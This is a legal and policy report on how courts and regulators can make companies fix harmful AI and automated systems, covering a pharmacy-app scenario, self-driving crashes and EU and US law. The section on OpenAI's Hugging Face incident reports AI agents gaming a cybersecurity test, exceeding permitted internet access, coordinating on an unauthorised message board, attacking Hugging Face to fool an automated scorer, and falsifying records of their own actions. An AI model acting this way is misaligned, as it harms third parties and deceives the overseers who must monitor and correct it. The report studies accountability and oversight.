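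The court should find out what went wrong before it assigns these jobs. If Fenwick's original model gives safe answers and the contractor's extra training introduced the error, retraining the original would be a waste of time. The contractor or Harker's would have to correct the modified version. If the contractor had instead downloaded a model that Fenwick published, Fenwick might not know the modified version existed.

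Reactive fault also depends on what each company knew and when. Harker's might learn of the death within days, settle quietly with the family and never tell Fenwick. Fenwick could then hardly be at fault for failing to respond, even though the same model went on advising customers of other pharmacies. An order against Harker's should therefore require it to tell Fenwick what happened, and an order against Fenwick should require it to pass the warning on.

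Companies may also arrange their contracts to avoid responsibility. Diamantis expects this if the law uses a simple rule to decide who controls an algorithm, because companies can divide control in many ways. His more flexible test is harder to evade, but proving control under it takes more time and money. A court could reduce the problem by giving each company its own tasks and then testing the app that customers use. If the app still recommended fatal doses, neither company could satisfy the court by blaming the other.

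### OpenAI investigates itself

The Hugging Face incident raises far fewer questions about shared control. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and wanted the results, so Diamantis's test would probably attribute the agents' conduct to OpenAI. Nobody died and the case never reached a criminal court, but OpenAI voluntarily carried out several of Fisse and Braithwaite's steps.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes agents that kept looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test when they could not solve its tasks. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. It also had software for monitoring the agents' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

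Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and others getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. As at P&O, people in one part of the company knew something that those in charge of the response did not. This would be relevant to proactive fault, but reactive fault for the intrusion would depend mainly on what OpenAI did from 20 July, when it found that its agents were connected to the breach.

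The developer told Hugging Face and the public the next day, paused some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain capability use tools in this kind of training or testing. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Hugging Face did not sue, and Slabe reports that the two companies formed a partnership to repair the damage.

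At OpenAI's invitation, three outsiders also spent six days at its offices: two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models.

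OpenAI described looking up solutions as a primary cause of the attack on Hugging Face, although it also said that many agents carried on after finding the answers. METR, an outside group, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that already has them and wants to disguise how it got them.

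METR was much less independent than a court's monitor would be. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned reforms, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

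Neither report created a legal duty to act on its findings. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to any American state. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois. Most incidents these laws cover involve actual injury, death or enormous damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

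Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI but does not settle whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. On 10 August, before METR published its findings, a California emergency services official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

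LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators. But the relevant duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. A duty to report an incident does not by itself make a company correct the cause, though some regulators have stronger powers over AI developers.

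A court using Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme could have turned OpenAI's promises into an order. The monitoring rule and the 30-minute limit are specific enough for an outsider to check. The court could also have made OpenAI explain why the warning in May did not reach the right people, and let a monitor see the explanation. For now, OpenAI can drop either rule without disobeying a court. If it dropped a rule but kept advertising it, Bant's view that unused policies are a form of misleading conduct might support a claim against it, but the claim would be about the advertising.

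Court-ordered remediation could discourage voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published more than the American laws clearly required and gave outsiders material that could help a prosecutor. A developer expecting prosecution might let its lawyers decide what to release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations of the worst incidents, in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. But with a court order, investigators could get that access even from an unwilling developer, and they would not have to worry about being invited back.

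## What was changed after self-driving systems killed or injured people?

Cars that do some or all of the driving have a longer record of physical harm followed by technical repairs than any other kind of AI. People have died in crashes involving these cars since at least 2016, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers did not injure anyone. In three well-documented American cases, Uber, Cruise and Tesla changed their software without an order from a criminal court. Of the three companies, only Cruise faced a criminal charge, over what it had told a regulator about a crash.

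### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

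The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, because it used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for it.

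With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if hard braking could no longer prevent a crash. Uber relied on Vasquez to respond in such an emergency. The Volvo's own automatic braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but Uber had disabled it because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

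Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. A few months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors seldom checked the footage. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones.

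The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak driver supervision, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to the attorney for another county, Sheila Polk. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. She made the decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

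Prosecuting Uber may have been difficult partly because it was hard to attribute a crime to the company. Even under *respondeat superior*, Uber would probably not have been criminally liable for Vasquez's conduct, because a driver who watches television at work is not trying to benefit her employer. The prosecutor would have had to base a case on the decisions to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and remove the second crew member. Several people may have made those decisions, and each decision might have seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

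Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only". Vasquez had ignored the road for long periods, but the NTSB describes such lapses as a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) argues that requiring a human to watch over an AI system at all times conflicts with what is known about human attention and can turn the human into a scapegoat. Uber had already caught 18 other drivers on their phones, so punishing Vasquez was unlikely to make future drivers more attentive.

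Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, the only compulsory measure against the company that the NTSB describes. By the time Uber resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it had changed a good deal:

- The Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, and Uber's own software no longer waited before braking in an emergency.
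- The software allowed for jaywalkers and kept track of an object's past positions even when its label changed.
- Each car carried two employees, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the development team, took over training and operational safety.
- Uber tested only on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph.

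Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. This is reasonable evidence that Uber had fixed the faults that killed her, but much weaker evidence that the car could handle other dangers, because the engineers already knew what the simulated pedestrian would do.

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It asked Uber to finish a formal system for managing safety, which the company expected to take four or five years. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require developers to submit a safety plan before testing, which the state had not done in the year and a half since the crash.

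Under Fisse's definition, Uber would probably have avoided reactive fault, since it corrected the most obvious failings within nine months. A court order could still have helped, because Uber was free to reverse any of its changes and nobody made it say who had decided to remove the second crew member or whether that person had been held accountable.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and the company had designed it to move out of traffic after some kinds of crash.

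The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the dragging. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

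On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to deploy them to the public. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the danger of the vehicles and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could regain its permits only by satisfying the department that it had corrected the deficiencies. The suspension worked much like a remediation order, but it came 22 days after the crash and did not require a trial.

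Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. It filed the report on 7 November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and repairs it free of charge, often wirelessly if the defect is in software. NHTSA recorded that this recall affected 950 vehicles. Cruise updated its supervised test cars remotely and committed to repairing the driverless ones before they returned to service.

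Cruise repaired the software in about five weeks, but the consequences of its reports to NHTSA lasted much longer. Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles within a day of learning about them and send an update on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first described it in writing on 3 November.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to NHTSA's *Consent Order* and a $1.5 million penalty. It had to produce a plan for reporting crashes properly. Every 90 days, it also had to report its cars' mileage and traffic violations, its important software updates, and the benchmarks it used to decide whether its cars were safe enough to expand the service. The order ran for two years, with a possible third, and NHTSA could enforce it in federal court.

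Two months later, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence NHTSA's investigation. They suspended the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise admitted the offence, paid a $500,000 fine and promised a safety compliance programme with annual reports to the prosecutors.

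Cruise hid less from NHTSA than the charge might suggest. Its employees tried to show the regulator the video on the morning after the crash, but the part showing the dragging failed to play. They sent a full copy that day. The company's offence was to omit the dragging from a report that specifically required "post-crash details", and it did not correct the omission ten days later.

Cruise paid $2 million in the two federal settlements, all of it for what it had told the government rather than for running over the woman or dragging her. The authorities had good reason to pursue the reports, because a regulator that does not know about a defect cannot make anyone correct it. The charge was also far easier to prove than one based on the crash. Prosecutors needed to show only that the form left out information, and what Cruise's staff knew and intended. They did not have to explain how the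 software had misclassified the collision or persuade a court to treat the car's driving as the company's own act.

This supports Fisse and Braithwaite's view that a company's response can be easier to judge than the harm itself, but it does not test the hardest part of their scheme. Cruise repaired the defect quickly, so it was probably not at reactive fault for the dragging under Fisse's definition, although Braithwaite would treat the omission as evidence against the company. A prosecutor who had to prove the repair inadequate would still have needed to examine the software.

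The prosecutors also gave Cruise credit because employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Those employees may have deserved to lose their jobs, but giving credit for their departure gives other companies a reason to find people they can dismiss. The reporting duties soon lost most of their purpose because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, less than three months after the consent order.

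### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Cruise had one defect, which its engineers could find and correct. Tesla's problem was closer to Uber's, because it depended on how people behave when a machine does most of the driving. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter.

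NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in August 2021 and examined roughly 1,000 crashes. It found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 after discussions with the regulator. The company accepted that Autopilot's controls might not always be enough to prevent misuse, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

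The remedy was a software update for just over two million cars. According to Teslarati, the update added additional checks on drivers when they switched on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, used it away from major highways, or approached traffic lights or stop signs. A driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

Within five months, NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. By then it knew of at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA had also tested the cars with the camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had therefore left drivers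 to decide whether to use a safety measure meant to prevent their own inattention, much as Calder's fitter could switch off the light curtain.

Auto Dealer Today reports that NHTSA was also concerned about some later Tesla updates that appeared related to the same dangers, and wanted to know why Tesla had not included them in the recall. A manufacturer has to report its progress on a recall every quarter, but the regulator may have no comparable record of what an ordinary update changed and how many cars received it.

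By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That rate of almost 99% would be excellent for a recall that required a visit to a garage, but it measures only whether Tesla delivered the software. The 20 crashes do not show whether the update worked either, since some drivers will crash even with a good warning system. A fair comparison would need crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, adjusted for road type.

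NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result from its inquiry into the Autopilot remedy, which it opened more than two and a half years ago. In July 2026, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

Tesla would be the hardest of the three companies to judge under Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, because it delivered the promised update to almost every car. A court would have to decide whether that response was unreasonably weak, and a judge is unlikely to do so in 90 days if the regulator's engineers need years. An order could make the decision easier by stating in advance what the update had to achieve, for instance that warnings must begin within a set number of seconds even when something blocks the camera.

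### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The British Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* to settle many of these questions before driverless cars became common. The Act sets out who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle, how the government can investigate it and what the company behind it can be made to do. When Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) reviewed the Act in August 2025, only Part 7, which contains general provisions, was in force. The rest depended on further regulations, and the government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

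The Act covers vehicles that can drive without human input for at least part of a journey. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a company takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and that the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the driving while the automated features are on. If the vehicle injures someone, the authorities therefore already know which company to approach. This removes one of the two worst difficulties in applying Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme to AI, which is deciding who should receive the order.

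The Act's scheme would not have helped in every one of the three American cases. It excludes driver assistance systems such as Autopilot, and Uber's test car relied on a safety driver. Only Cruise's car resembles the vehicles Parliament had in mind.

The table compares the Act's main powers with the steps of Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme.

| Purpose | Under the Act | Under Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme |
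|---|---|---|
| Find out what happened | Government-appointed inspectors investigate incidents to improve safety, without assigning blame. Separately, the authorities can obtain warrants to search a company's premises. | The company investigates itself under outside supervision. |
| Correct the danger | The transport secretary issues a compliance notice, with reasons and a deadline. | A court makes a remediation order once a prosecutor has proved the act element. |
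| Help the victims | A redress notice can make the company put right or compensate for harm, alongside what insurers pay. | The court can order compensation. |
| Stop a continuing danger | The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. | The authorities move up the enforcement pyramid. |
| Punish disobedience | The company risks a monetary penalty and its authorisation. | The company commits the second-stage offence. |
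| Punish dishonesty | Giving false safety information or withholding it is a crime, with an aggravated version where someone dies or suffers serious injury. | A cover-up is strong evidence of reactive fault. |

A compliance notice can list the actions a company must take or describe the result it must achieve. After a crash like the one in San Francisco, the minister could require a company's cars to stay still whenever someone might be underneath them, and leave the engineers to work out how. This suits software well, because the company understands its own system far better than a civil servant does. But the result must be specific, because requiring a company to make its cars "adequately safe" would cause the same arguments as Boeing's promise of an adequate compliance programme.

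Before issuing a notice, the transport secretary must warn the company and consider its reply. That could take weeks, so the Act also allows an authorisation to be suspended urgently when there is no time for these steps. A regulator could take the cars off the road first and negotiate the repair afterwards, as California did with Cruise.

Unlike Fisse and Braithwaite's court, the minister does not have to wait for a death or prove any part of a crime. The drawback is that nobody publicly condemns the company, because compliance notices are civil sanctions. Parliament reserved the Act's most serious corporate offences for dishonesty about safety, so a company that candidly reported a dangerous fault and then did almost nothing about it could lose money and its authorisation but would not be guilty of those offences. If someone died, prosecutors would have to rely on corporate manslaughter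 or general safety law. A second-stage offence would cover the company's failure to deal with the fault it had reported.

Individuals can also be liable for the dishonesty offences, including senior managers and a person the company has nominated in advance. Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme has a similar rule. The Act's rule gives the nominated person a strong reason to check what the company tells the government, but less reason to check whether a repair has worked.

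It is uncertain how severe the civil sanctions will be in practice. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles and sanctions systems*, a study by the research company Ipsos, examines how regulators in other industries use their powers, to help the government decide how to use these sanctions. The power to suspend may matter more than the largest penalties. Cruise had to stop carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco when it lost its permits, whereas its federal penalties totaled $2 million and came a year later.

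## Who can already order an AI developer to change or withdraw a model?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order developers to change or withdraw general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It can fine a developer that refuses. In June 2026, the US government used a law meant for controlling exports to make Anthropic withdraw two models. California and New York have passed laws specifically about the most advanced models, but these mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will let a minister order repairs to a self-driving car, but it does not cover general-purpose AI models.

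### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, and the heaviest apply to models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect in the EU and can spread widely through products that use the model. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office.

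A report does not compel a repair. For that, the Commission can use the measures listed in *Article 93*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act. Where it is necessary and appropriate, the Commission can ask a provider to:

- meet its duties on technical documents, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU;
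- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls this a "request", but the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider's side and find that it failed to comply intentionally or negligently. The provider can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it.

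This resembles the second stage of Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, because the Commission can punish disobedience separately from the original breach. However, the fine is administrative, so the provider is not convicted of a crime. Article 101 applies only to providers, so a manager who decided to ignore the Commission would face no penalty under it.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can require a safety improvement, but, oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawing a model altogether. The Commission cannot avoid the evaluation by using the first item on the list, because that item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to reduce systemic risks. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would probably evaluate a model before withdrawing it anyway.

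According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Office can start an evaluation if a provider's documents give too little information, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The Office can appoint experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine, whereas METR's investigators entered OpenAI's offices by invitation and on OpenAI's terms.

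A provider can also offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. Braithwaite observed the Australian competition regulator reach a similar result with enforceable undertakings. The Commission should insist on promises specific enough to check, since Article 101 does not list a broken promise as a separate ground for a fine.

These powers would be hard to use after a single death. After the fictional death linked to Harker's pharmacy app, the Commission could require Fenwick to correct its model only if an evaluation suggested a danger on a much larger scale, perhaps because hundreds of other health apps used the same model. An order to withdraw a model would also achieve little if the developer had never released it, as was the case with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

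In 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. However, developers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Orders about finished AI products

The same amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office stronger powers over some AI products. The office now oversees most products whose maker also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

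If the AI Office finds that one of these products breaches the Act, it can order the company to correct the breach within a reasonable period. The company must explain how it intends to comply and afterwards describe what it did. If it ignores the order, it faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. The AI Office can add a daily payment of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that could mean a fine of €300 million plus about €1.4 million a day. A daily payment suits remediation because the company saves money by finishing sooner.

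The AI Office can inspect the company's premises in the EU, question its staff and appoint outside experts. If the company offers binding promises and breaks them, the AI Office can fine it or reopen the case. It must also publish its decisions, naming the company and stating any penalty. That provides some of the public condemnation that civil sanctions usually lack.

Among laws that specifically cover general-purpose AI, the EU AI Act comes closest to Fisse and Braithwaite's scheme, since it combines an order, a deadline, a report and a separate penalty for disobedience. But the AI Office has to prove a breach of the Act, whereas a court in their scheme would need proof that the company's operations caused a harm. The AI Office's order is also meant to secure compliance with the Act, so it would not normally require a company to discipline anyone or compensate a family.

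For now, the AI Office has few product safety rules to enforce. The amendments postponed the Act's main safety requirements, which cover "high-risk" systems. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need independent safety checks, such as many medical devices. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI are already in force.

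The ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, contains something close to reactive fault. It took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider can break the ban without intending its system to generate such material, if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation's explanatory text, those safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. A provider that learned of such misuse and did nothing could therefore break the law even if no one had ordered it to act.

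The Act will require a more complete response to a death involving a high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a death within 10 days of learning about the incident, and most other serious incidents within 15. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause, because a routine software update could otherwise replace the version that killed someone. The authorities have seven days after the report to take appropriate measures.

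A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, even without an incident or an order (European Commission, *Article 20*). This duty has the same postponed dates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 20*), so until then the Act's most detailed remediation rules will do little after a death.

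A death involving Harker's app could concern several authorities. The AI Office would not supervise the app, because Harker's did not build the model. If the app counts as a medical device, a national regulator would enforce the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. Until then, the regulator would have to rely on medical device law, which already requires manufacturers to report and correct dangers. Only the Commission could act against Fenwick's model under the AI Act, and Fenwick would have to do any retraining itself.

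The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and that qualified outside evaluators are even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's record with social media companies is mixed. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining power over the largest platforms, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year, and a family waiting for a dangerous model to be corrected would need much faster action.

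### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

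A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers some incidents with one victim, such as a death caused by losing control of a model. But Fenwick's fatal advice would probably not qualify, because nobody had lost control of the model in any ordinary sense.

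The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports and can pass them to other authorities, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer fix, restrict or withdraw a model. The state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to report an incident, publishes a misleading statement about its safety work or breaks its own framework. A developer that reported a fatal incident on time could therefore leave the model unchanged without owing this penalty, unless its framework had promised a correction.

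California's SB 53 lets employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a danger ask a court for an injunction against the developer. The injunction stays in force while the developer appeals. Legislators could have let the Attorney General seek injunctions under the law too, but they did not. The law also gives members of the public at risk from a developer's model no way to get one.

The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to a remediation order, except that the company writes the terms. If OpenAI put its 30-minute rule for serious alerts in its framework, breaking the rule could cost the company up to $1 million. But OpenAI could delete the rule, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company under a court order would have to persuade the court to change the order's terms.

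The size of the penalty is another weakness. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the $1 million maximum is about an hour's revenue, while a penalty of 3% of revenue would be $300 million. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer could pay the maximum with 0.2% of its revenue. The Attorney General might collect more by proving several violations, but a single decision not to fix a model may not violate SB 53 at all.

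SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, which might include breaches of SB 53. An injunction on that basis could make a developer follow its framework, but the court would need some other legal duty to order changes the framework did not promise. State consumer-protection law is one possible source of that duty, and Slabe notes that Alabama's Attorney General used it to subpoena OpenAI in August 2026.

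### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendments removed what might have been the best legal basis for an order. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a developer had broken that ban, a court could have ordered it to withdraw the model or reduce the risk. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. The amending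 bill repealed the original article and replaced it with one focused on transparency and reporting, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Hochul had a reasonable point about specificity, since "unreasonable risk" would probably have caused the same arguments as Boeing's promise of an adequate compliance programme. But legislators could have kept the ban and let a regulator define the risk in more detail. The final law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules.

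New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. Amendments to the act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The higher maximum for repeat violations gives developers some reason to improve without specifying what they should change.

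It is less clear than in California whether New York's RAISE Act itself will let the state seek a court order. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) described injunctions as an available remedy, but it appeared in January, before the amendments became law. New York's Attorney General has a separate, long-standing power to seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. Under either power, the court would be enforcing duties that mainly concern transparency. It could readily order a developer to report an incident, but would struggle to find grounds in the Act for ordering the developer to retrain a model.

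### Federal orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete AI models since 2021. It acts against unfair or deceptive business practices and breaches of particular laws, such as the one protecting children's privacy online, but has no special power over AI. Most companies settle and agree to an order.

The first well-known case involved Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed using its users' pictures. Deleting only the photos would have let it keep the models and algorithms, the most valuable things it had made from them.

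In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app for children. The government alleged that the companies had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms built from it.

The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is more relevant to physical harm, because the FTC objected to how the company had used AI as well as how it had handled data. Rite Aid's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or searched some of them. The FTC banned the company from using the technology for security in its shops for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same. Rite Aid was a deployer, so the case shows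 that an order against one company can be written to cover models held by others, though it cannot bind a supplier that was not a party to the case.

Breaking an FTC order can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation. A federal court approved the Kurbo settlement, so ignoring its terms could also be contempt. These are second-stage penalties, although the ordinary FTC one is civil. They may still not be used. The FTC accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 order about data security, but the company, which was bankrupt by then, received a tougher order and no fine.

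The FTC could try a similar approach with a developer whose model gave dangerous advice, perhaps by arguing that selling the model without proper tests was unfair. It would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. Deleting the model would be drastic if the fault lay in a small part of its behaviour, and other customers might depend on the model. The reasoning in the earlier cases was simpler because the companies were giving up something they had built with data they should not have used.

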